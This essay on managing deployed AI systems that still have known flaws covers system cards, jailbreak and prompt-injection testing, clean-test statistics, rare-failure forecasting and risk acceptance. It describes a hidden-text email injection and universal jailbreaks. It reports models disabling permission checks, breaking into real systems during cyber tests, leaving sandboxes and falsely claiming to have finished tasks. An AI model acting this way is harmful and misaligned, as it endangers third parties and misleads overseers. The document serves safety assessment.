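# Assuring AI Systems Already in Use When Testing Found Unresolved Flaws

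## Why AI systems are released with known flaws

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue a text by training on an enormous body of text. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell these models as chatbots, coding assistants and agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). Developers test each new model before releasing it and nearly always find faults. They fix some and release the model with the rest, which they often describe in a report published the same day.

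Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026, is a typical case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a test with plainly harmful requests in seven languages. The model's answers were harmless 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, the company's previous release. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. In one conversation, the model declined to name a dose for injection but then described in detail how to make the injection safer. The grading was strict, and many of the failing answers discouraged drug use. Still, Anthropic knew of the weakness, published it and released the model.

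### What is in service

On Anthropic's own website, the same model scored 99.53% on the same test. The difference came from the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic had not retrained the model. With the system prompt, the share of sensitive but innocent requests that the model refused also rose, from 0% to 0.34%. The improvement is limited to the website, because businesses that build their own products on the model write their own system prompts and do not inherit Anthropic's.

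The model is only one part of what people use. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines a deployed large language model system as one or more models together with their prompts, safety policies, memory, tool connections, monitoring and human operators. A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. To change them, the developer has to train the model again, which is slow and can unintentionally change other behaviour. A system prompt, by contrast, is a page or more of text that someone can rewrite in an afternoon. Safeguard classifiers are separate, smaller models that screen requests or outputs and can block them. Tools are whatever the model can operate, such as a browser, a terminal or a mailbox. Account rules determine who gets access to which version.

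A developer can change each of these without changing the others. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is open to everyone and has classifiers that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser classifiers and is available only to customers Anthropic has vetted. The November release keeps the same arrangement, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A developer can also change only the safeguards after release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and by June 11 it had changed how one group of classifiers behaved and corrected the document to match.

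When a classifier stops a request to Fable 5.1, an older model often answers instead (Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Claude Opus 5 for biology). A customer who chose only Fable 5.1 may therefore get answers from three models. The tools a model can use matter just as much. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. A test result for one combination of models and tools may therefore not hold for another.

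### The vocabulary of testing

Pre-deployment testing is all the tests that a developer, or an outsider it invites, runs on a system before release, such as the seven-language test of harmful requests. Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave or get past its safeguards. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 attack software with publicly known weaknesses. It got no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by combining innocent-looking pieces from Fable 5.1 with the work of a second, less capable model.

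Red teamers often look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for only a single task, while a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute took only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5 to answer one-off questions about finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

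The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read on the user's behalf. Anthropic gives the example of an email with invisible text that tells an agent to forward the last month of internal messages. When the owner of the inbox asks for a summary, the agent forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to know who the owner is and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

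A model can take a misaligned action, meaning one that its user or developer did not want, without an attacker being involved. It usually does so as a shortcut to finishing the job. Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use caught the new model starting helper agents with their permission checks switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a model starts work when the user has only asked a question.

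A system card is a developer's published report on its tests of its own model, and it is usually the fullest account that outsiders get. The one for Claude Fable 5 runs to more than 300 pages. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues for an overall level of risk across all its models.

### Assurance, and what it is not

Assurance is justified confidence, based on stated evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Testing supplies only the evidence. For example, a contractor found no universal jailbreak in 74 hours, but someone still has to argue from that result to what a determined criminal could do in six months.

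Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, and an auditor could check whether the company follows it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, treats compliance with rules as a separate thing to monitor from whether a system works as intended and whether it withstands attack. This separation is right, because a developer can file every document the law requires about an agent that still obeys instructions in a stranger's email.

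Whether an AI system is safe does not depend on what anyone knows about it, so an untested system may be safe and a thoroughly tested one may be unsafe. In June 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in its models as very low. By September it had raised the rating to low, citing greater uncertainty after it learned of incidents during cybersecurity tests. The danger from the models already in service had not changed, but the case for confidence in them had weakened.

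An assurance claim specifies the system, its use, its safeguards, and the date or event at which the claim expires. Anthropic's browser tests show why each is needed. The company ran Fable 5.1 as a browsing agent in its product Claude Cowork, in 110 artificial environments that each contained a prompt injection, with ten attempts in each. None of the 1,100 attempts succeeded with the strongest safeguards on, and 29 succeeded without safeguards. A developer might therefore claim that Fable 5.1, browsing in Cowork with those safeguards on, resists prompt injection well enough for ordinary office work until the company changes the model, Cowork or the safeguards, or attackers find better methods. The claim would not hold for writing code, where a strong automated attacker succeeded in 12.80% of its attempts even with detectors for injected instructions switched on.

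The true failure rate could be above zero even though the test found no failures in 110 environments. Suppose the environments were a random sample of what agents meet in real use, and the true failure rate was 2.7% of environments. The chance of seeing no failures would be 0.973^110, or about one in twenty, so the test cannot comfortably rule out a rate that high. The sample was also not random. Anthropic's testers devised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused them on Fable 5.1. An attacker who worked directly on Fable 5.1 might do better.

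None of this requires a flawless system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its argument about misaligned models from numbered claims, the second of which is that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". This claim presupposes that known misalignment exists and asserts that the damage from it is limited.

### Why flaws are still open on release day

AI systems are released with known flaws partly because testing and repairs take time. When Claude Fable 5 went on sale in June, the UK AI Security Institute was still testing its safeguards, and it described its findings as interim results from "a compressed testing window". The model also handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors had. Anthropic dealt with most of this through the system prompt and left the repair in training to later models. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable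 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had set the safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model both safely and quickly. They would sometimes catch harmless requests, and they came into play in fewer than 5% of sessions. The shortage of time was therefore partly Anthropic's own choice, since it could have delayed the release.

Delaying release would not have removed every known flaw, however, because most flaws in a model appear only some of the time. Rao and colleagues note that the same input can produce a range of behaviour. Anthropic found the worked-around safeguards and disabled permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A fault that occurs in 0.01% of completions would appear about 100 times in a million, but a test of 5,000 completions would miss it about three times in five.

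Attackers can keep trying until a rare failure occurs. The technology news site VentureBeat reported, from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, that prompt injections against the model while it operated a computer through the screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The much slower rise suggests that attacks succeed almost immediately in some situations and hardly ever in others, a difference that a single average doesn't show.

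The attackers also improve. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in red teaming, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios with no injection detectors in place, and 9.26% of its attempts succeeded. It then built a stronger attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, which succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against the same model in the same scenarios. Anthropic objects that the set-up is very generous to the attacker, which practises on the scenarios it will face and gets 200 tries at each. That is a fair point about the absolute numbers, but the comparison still shows that measured weakness can grow sixfold without any change to the model.

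All of the newer attacker's successes were on requests answered by Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answers when a classifier steps in. None of the attacks worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Holding back a new model does not remove the flaws of older models already in use. In the browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded 6.04% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.64% of the time against Fable 5.1, so a delay would have left users with the more vulnerable model. But Fable 5 did better on harmful requests without a system prompt, scoring 96.94% to Fable 5.1's 94.67%. The flaws of older models are a good argument for releasing a new one only to the extent that it replaces them and people use it for much the same work. Fable 5.1 is also more capable at cyberattacks than Fable 5, so releasing it increases that danger.

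Makers of ordinary software reached this position decades ago, and they deal with it through vulnerability management, a routine for handling weaknesses in programs that are already running. A researcher reports a flaw, and it receives a number in a public catalogue. Analysts score how serious it is, commonly on a scale from 0 to 10. Each organisation then ranks the flaws in its own systems, patches those it can and accepts the others for a time, ideally recording the decision and the reason for it. Large organisations always have more flaws than they can patch, and they keep operating despite them. These methods apply only partly to AI. A software patch normally removes a flaw by replacing faulty lines of code, but a model has no such lines to replace, and a prompt that fails to trigger a flaw today may succeed on the next try.

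An AI developer thus has a system that people rely on, has published a list of the system's flaws, and has no prospect of ever eliminating them all. What would justify keeping such a system running?

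## What counts as a known flaw, and when it is resolved

To justify running a system with known flaws, a developer first has to establish which flaws the system has and what it has done about each. For ordinary software this is mostly record-keeping, but with a language model people can disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw, whether two findings are the same flaw, and whether a repair has worked.

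### Flaws and related notions

A known flaw is an undesirable behaviour or weakness that testing has found and nobody has removed. Calling a behaviour undesirable requires a standard. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) notes that no universal definition of good and bad behaviour exists for language models. Vassilev, a researcher at NIST, therefore measures a model against whatever policy its operator has adopted. We can say that a poor test score shows a flaw only after comparing the behaviour with that policy. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content, while its predecessor scored 0.943. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate text containing hateful material, which its policy allows, so the fault was in the test.

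"Known" excludes flaws that nobody has found or that only an attacker has found. In its August risk report, Anthropic argues separately about known and unknown misalignment because they need different evidence. A developer can study a known flaw and estimate its harm. For unknown flaws, Anthropic has to argue from its experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones, and how hard it has looked for flaws.

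A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit on purpose. Many flaws are not vulnerabilities. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model goes beyond what its user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. This flaw involves no attacker, and the person harmed is usually the user.

A limitation is something that a system cannot do. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a programming task that is impossible to complete. Failing the task is a limitation, but in 29% of samples the model falsely reported that it had finished, which is a flaw. GPT-5.4 did so in 7% of samples. A limitation can also become a flaw when the stated use changes. For example, a chatbot's poor reading of X-rays becomes a flaw if a company sells the chatbot to clinics for that purpose.

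A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, and an incident is an event in which a flaw appears in operation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case with a hazard, a flaw and incidents. Claude models taking cybersecurity tests were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misconfiguration they were online, and in four cases they broke into the systems of real organisations. The hazard was the open connection, the flaw was the models' tendency to discount signs that their targets were real, and the incidents were the break-ins. Closing the connection removes the hazard but does not fix the flaw. One of the break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, so for about seven months nobody had connected it with any known flaw.

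A hazard can be a deliberate choice rather than a mistake. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, it deliberately switched on internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

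### One prompt or a whole class

An instance of a flaw is a single prompt or conversation that produces the bad behaviour. Its class is all the prompts and conversations that produce it for the same reason. Software security catalogues the two separately. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list records individual flaws in particular products, and the Common Weakness Enumeration records the kinds of mistake that cause them. A programmer who fixes one instance knows which lines were wrong and can search the rest of the code for the same mistake.

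Nobody can yet do this reliably with a language model, so testers usually have to infer the class from the model's behaviour. If reworded versions of a prompt also work, and work on other forbidden requests, they conclude that the versions share a cause. This inference can go wrong in either direction. For example, two prompts that look alike may succeed for different reasons, in which case a repair that stops one will not stop the other.

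For GPT-5.6, OpenAI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it produced forbidden output on several examples. Testers then tried the attack on longer work, such as the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work for only one task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and the effort required would rise steeply if the attacker needed a new jailbreak for each one. This is a good reason to prioritize universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity, but a weaker one where a single answer can do the harm, such as bad advice to someone in a mental health crisis.

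### Four states

A developer can assign each known flaw one of four states. In the table, a compensating control is a measure that limits the harm a flaw can do while the flaw remains.

| State | What is true of the flaw | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Testing has shown it, and nobody has limited it or accepted it | The finding itself |
| Mitigated | The model still has it, but a compensating control limits how often it appears or how much harm it does | The control works on the reported instance and on new variants, in the version that users get |
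| Accepted | Someone with the authority to do so has decided to run the system with the remaining risk | A record of the reason, the conditions, and the date or event that ends the acceptance |
| Resolved | The behaviour no longer occurs above a stated rate anywhere in its class | Enough failed attempts to revive it, preferably by people who did not make the repair |

A flaw can be both mitigated and accepted, because mitigation is a fact about the system and acceptance is a decision someone makes about it. A mitigated flaw that nobody has accepted still belongs in the backlog of unfinished findings. A single new attack can also reopen a class of flaws that everyone had considered closed.

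The software approach to flaws fits AI systems worst in its definition of "resolved". An AI model has no faulty lines of code to remove, and a repaired model may still fail on one attempt in 50,000, so the definition has to include a failure rate. Developers also often repair a jailbreak by retraining a classifier on the reported prompts, which may block those prompts but miss most others of the same class.

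### Three cases from 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026. In six hours of expert work, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak that got forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final configuration because the version it received was misconfigured.

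The fix may well have worked. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its campaigns with other outside testers. But no outsider had confirmed that the control worked against the jailbreak the institute found in the version on sale, so by the standard in the table the flaw was still open. A developer could honestly record it as "mitigation applied, not verified", but not as resolved.

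The institute tested GPT-5.6, released on July 9, in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks and then attacking again after OpenAI improved the system. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. Some worked for long tasks, such as discovering software weaknesses and writing the code to exploit them, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

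OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running a single chip for about 80 years, on automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of CyberGym tasks using the best jailbreak and 83.6% without one, so an attacker who got past the safeguards would have had nearly all of the model's capability. With the safeguards then in place, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After further mitigations, it succeeded on none.

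That zero applies to one attack. OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make them hard to find. Its monitoring system caught 80.6% of a deliberately difficult set of cybersecurity cases and 94.8% of a similar set in biology. The reported jailbreaks were thus mitigated, but universal jailbreaks as a class remained open. OpenAI also accepted that class of flaw when it judged the safeguards sufficient for general release.

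The third case concerns sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5.5 in its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), as much less likely than recent models to act outside its boundaries. How often a Claude model leaves a sandbox depends heavily on what one counts as leaving. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something outside that would help with the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misused what they found there far less often. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, an article for the French technology site Clubic, puts the misuse rate at 0.6% to 1.6% for the latest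 models and 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5.

So an "escape rate" of 1.5% could describe a model that leaves its sandbox a quarter of the time and usually behaves well once outside. Multiplying the rate by the number of agents in use also wouldn't predict incidents, because every Siren sandbox has a hole and a reason to go through it, and nobody knows how many real sandboxes are like that. These conditions probably raise the measured rate above the rate in ordinary work, but a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual, which would lower the measured rate.

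O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that simple measures at deployment, such as telling the model what the sandbox is and what its rules are, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A reduction of that size would lower a rate of 25% to 1%. The flaw would then be mitigated but not resolved, because the same model would presumably reach outside as often as before in a sandbox without those instructions.

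Anthropic used a different kind of mitigation for Opus 5.5. It found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, the most severe level on its scale, but it set the cybersecurity classifiers to block more than it wanted in the long run. It says the extra blocking is temporary while it works on reducing false alarms.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that a developer repairs a flaw, runs n tests and sees no failures. Let p be the true chance of failure in a single use. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the p for which this chance equals 5%:

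(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It gives the 2.7% limit for Anthropic's 110 browser environments, since 3/110 is about 0.027.

Ten thousand clean tests put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.03%. If people use the system 100 million times a day, that still allows up to 30,000 failures a day, though the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to one failure a day, a developer would need 300 million clean tests, and a single failure among them would raise the limit to nearly five a day.

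The calculation also favors the developer because it assumes the tests are independent draws from real use. Testers often write a small number of scenarios and reword each many times. If they wrote 50 scenarios with 200 versions each, and the versions of a scenario tend to pass or fail together, then the 10,000 tests provide little more information than 50 would. The limit is then closer to 6% than to 0.03%.

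Real users also ask for things that testers did not think of. Attackers deliberately look for ways to make the system fail, and once one of them finds a method, thousands of others can copy it. A test can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure if the model recognises that it is being tested. In 22.1% of Apollo's samples, GPT-5.5 expressed at least moderate awareness that it was in an alignment test. Apollo later measured 16% for GPT-5.6 and 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, but warned that the lower figure might mean only that the awareness had become harder to see.

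OpenAI tests models under conditions closer to real use by replaying past conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, it took ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow such use of their data. It deleted the last answer in each, had the new model write a replacement, and graded the replacements automatically. It predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy, without counting its other safeguards. At 100 million turns a day, that would be 8,600 violations a day. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past traffic and compared the predictions with what had actually happened. They were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

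The replay method works well when failures are common enough to count and people keep behaving as they did the month before. It is much less useful against attackers who try something new, or for failures too rare to appear in the sample.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn from tests in which nothing went wrong. A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time. The share of bad answers when the same question is asked a thousand times gives the question's "elicitation probability". Two questions that both look safe after one attempt may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion.

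Most of the danger lies in the few questions with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain worse ones. The method predicts how much worse. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test question.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten questions with the highest scores. Fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, relating each score to the fraction 1/n of questions that score at least as high.
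4. Extend the line to the fraction that matters in deployment. For 100,000 questions, that is the worst one in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. For many kinds of random quantity, the largest values follow one of a few standard patterns, one of which gives a straight line.

As an invented example of what the line implies, suppose the worst question in 100 gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 1,000 attempts. The values of −ln p are then 9.21 and 6.91, so each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −ln p by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.89, which means the worst question in 100,000 would get a harmful answer about 2% of the time. But a developer who tried each of 1,000 test questions once would probably have seen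 no harmful answers.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these questions and compared them with what happened on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were 2024 versions of Claude. The forecast for the worst question was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. Some misses were large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger, which is the worse kind of error for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

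Those tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for any useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time.

Small risks can also add up over many questions. If each of 100,000 questions has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

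The method assumes that test questions and real questions come from the same source, and the researchers did not study what happens when the sources differ. Their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The forecasts covered at most a 1,000-fold increase in scale, but going from 1,000 tests to 100 million daily uses is a 100,000-fold increase. A developer could use the method to estimate how much of a flaw remains after a repair if people keep asking the same sorts of questions, but it offers no protection against a new kind of attack.

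### Whether safeguards can ever be complete

If testing cannot show that a class of flaws is gone, one might hope to design safeguards that cover every case from the start. Vassilev argues that this is impossible. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth, in a form that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin gave it in 1974. The argument runs as follows:

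1. An operator has a policy, and a checker enforces it. The checker confirms a statement about a prompt only if the statement is true and the checker can verify a proof of it.
2. If prompts can have any length, there are infinitely many forbidden ones. Anyone who claims to have the longest can add some harmless text to it and get a longer one.
3. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
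4. Suppose that the checker could confirm this statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker confirms one, and outputs that prompt. Apart from a fixed part, the program needs only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. (For n = 1,000,000 that is 20 bits.) When n is large, the whole program is much shorter than n bits.
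5. A program shorter than n bits has now output the prompt, so the statement was false, and the checker should not have confirmed it. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

From this Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. That conclusion goes further than the proof. The truths that the checker cannot confirm concern the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a safeguard can block the prompt without knowing that length. The theorem also holds for a filter that blocks everything, yet no jailbreak gets through it. Such a filter is useless, which suggests that a more relevant theorem would have to prove that no safeguard can stop every harmful prompt while letting enough harmless ones through.

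Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length, so the number of possible prompts is finite but far too large to test. Part of this proof covers a case where the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. The checker fails to confirm the statement there only because it does not confirm false statements, so its failure gives a defender no information about attacks.

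His less formal argument is more convincing. Guardrails have to interpret language, and the same sentence can be a history question, a classroom exercise or a request for help with a crime, so a finite set of rules will misjudge some cases. The UK institute's success in every round against GPT-5.6 supports this conclusion more directly than the theorem does.

Vassilev's proof, if correct, shows only that at least one successful attack exists. It does not establish how many there are, how long an attacker would need to find one, or how much harm it would do. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no recipe, and that adding rules makes their work harder because old prompts may stop working. He recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating their policies. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) reached a similar view in *Impossibility Results in AI* after surveying theorems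 of this kind. Such theorems rule out a 100% guarantee of security, and some rest on assumptions that limit where they apply.

Safeguards that offer no guarantee can still differ greatly in how long they take to defeat. Manufacturers have long rated safes by the number of minutes they hold out against a burglar with tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) applied the same idea to two language models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. Both models had the same kind of flaw, but exploiting it took about forty times as much work in the later model.

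Jailbreak times did not keep rising in the institute's 2026 cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.5 took six hours to jailbreak in April. Claude Fable 5 took a few hours in June, for a jailbreak that worked only on one-off questions, and GPT-5.6 often took hours in July. These figures are hard to compare with the biology results or with each other. The GPT-5.6 testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see the classifiers' decisions in real time, which a real attacker could not do. It is also harder to decide what a model should refuse in cybersecurity, because defenders need much of the same help as attackers.

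Each figure also comes from very few searches. Suppose an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any hour of work. If the first one turns up after six hours, the true average time to find one could be from 1.6 to 237 hours, at 95% confidence. Ten separate searches that averaged six hours would narrow the range to between 3.5 and 12.5 hours.

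## When it is justified to keep a flawed system running

A developer that cannot remove a class of flaws from its model still has to decide whether to keep running it. If it keeps the model running, it accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

### Acceptance and neglect

Suppose a coding agent handles a million tasks a month and wrongly deletes files in 100 of them. Asking users to confirm each deletion prevents 90 of these errors. If each of the remaining ten costs the user about $500, the residual risk is $5,000 a month, which a company might reasonably accept. But if one in a thousand of the remaining deletions destroys something worth $1 million, these rare cases add an expected $10,000 a month (10 × 0.001 × $1,000,000), twice as much as the ordinary ones. An estimate of residual risk can therefore depend mostly on the worst cases, which tests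 usually provide the least evidence about.

A flaw counts as accepted, rather than neglected, only if someone with the authority to do so decided to keep the system running with it. Users can't see the difference, because the system runs with the flaw either way. A proper acceptance has a named owner, a reason, the compensating controls it depends on, an expiry date, and a list of events that would reopen the decision sooner. The expiry date is the easiest part to leave out, but without it an acceptance becomes neglect as soon as the people who made it move on to other work.

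Software teams record these decisions in two common ways. When a team cannot patch a weakness by the deadline in its company's security policy, it applies for an exception. For example, a hospital may own a scanner whose operating system no longer gets updates. The team explains that the hospital cannot afford a new scanner this year, disconnects the old one from the internet, and asks the head of security for a twelve-month exception. US federal agencies also keep a plan of action and milestones, which is a running list of known weaknesses, each with a responsible office, an estimate of the resources needed, and dated steps towards a repair. A senior official reviews the list and signs the system's authorization to operate, becoming answerable for the remaining risk. FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, has traditionally allowed 30 days to fix a high-risk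 weakness, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 for a low one.

These records fit AI models imperfectly. A milestone such as "install version 4.2 by March 1" makes sense only if a repair exists, but a developer that plans to train a flaw out of its next model cannot know whether the training will work. Who bears the risk is also a harder question, because the federal official accepts risk mainly for their own agency, while an AI developer accepts it for its customers and for strangers, such as the owner of a website that an agent breaks into. Those strangers never agreed to the risk, so there is a good case for letting outsiders see the developer's reasons for accepting it.

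### An acceptance on record

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) comes close to a complete risk acceptance. It covers the danger that someone with a basic scientific education might use Claude to help make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had added classifiers to block such help but expected people to get past them occasionally. It estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

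| Part of the acceptance | In a plan of action and milestones | In Anthropic's 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A responsible office and the official who signs | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy |
| Reason | Cost or operational need | Stricter safeguards would cost more than their benefits justified |
| Compensating controls | For example, disconnecting the machine | Classifiers, later screening of conversations, payments of up to $26,000 for reported jailbreaks, a watch on black markets |
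| Expiry | The scheduled completion date | A reassessment at least once a year |
| Reopening events | A new attack or a major change to the system | More jailbreaks than expected, a changed threat, a new model or product |

If one of these changes could seriously weaken the argument, the officer has to investigate and act within 30 days.

The estimate of jailbreaks was based partly on a public challenge. Of 339 people who got past an earlier set of classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, only four answered all eight, and each took an estimated 33 hours or more. The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller than those in the challenge, and it acknowledged that they might be less robust.

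Whether it is tolerable for protection to fail one day in ten, or about 36 days a year, depends on whether those days are scattered or consecutive. If they come singly, someone who needs help on 30 different days has to spread the project over most of a year. If they come in four stretches of nine days, the same person could ask dozens of questions in one stretch and save the answers. Anthropic assumed that a weapon-maker would need guidance over weeks or months, and said that its protection was weaker where a little guidance is enough.

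### The case for continued service

Developers who defend keeping a flawed system in service usually rely on some combination of four premises:

1. No available system is free of such flaws.
2. This system adds little risk beyond what is already available.
3. Monitoring and repair will limit the harm.
4. Withdrawal has costs of its own.

There is good evidence that no available system is free of such flaws. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, and models from several companies have broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A user who gives up one model because of these flaws will find similar ones in the next. But models can differ greatly in how flawed they are. When Anthropic recreated part of its worst cybersecurity incident as a test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time,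 compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A customer therefore has good reason to prefer the later two, even though all three are flawed. Comparing AI systems only with one another also leaves out the option of not using one. A clinic considering a diagnostic chatbot, for example, could go on relying on its doctors.

The claim that a system adds little risk is persuasive when attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, such as from a textbook or a rival's chatbot. But every developer can make this claim by pointing to the others, even when their combined risk is large. Suppose five developers each sell a model that has a working jailbreak on one day in ten, independently of the others. An attacker who can use any of the five will find a working jailbreak on 1 − 0.9^5 of days, or 41%. If one developer withdrew its model, the figure would fall to 34%, so each can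 truthfully claim to add only seven percentage points, though together they have raised it from zero to 41%. With ten such developers, each could claim to add only four points, though the attacker would succeed on 65% of days.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic used a fixed baseline, counting as harm whatever AI added to a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023. A competitor's careless release therefore could not make Anthropic's own model look safer. But one condition in the safety policy behind that report compares the model with "other available tools", a baseline that changes with the market. Both comparisons are legitimate, the one with current tools to estimate what a single developer's withdrawal would change today, and the one with 2023 to estimate how much danger the industry has added. A developer that reports only the comparison with current tools omits the part of the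 risk that only joint action or regulation could reduce.

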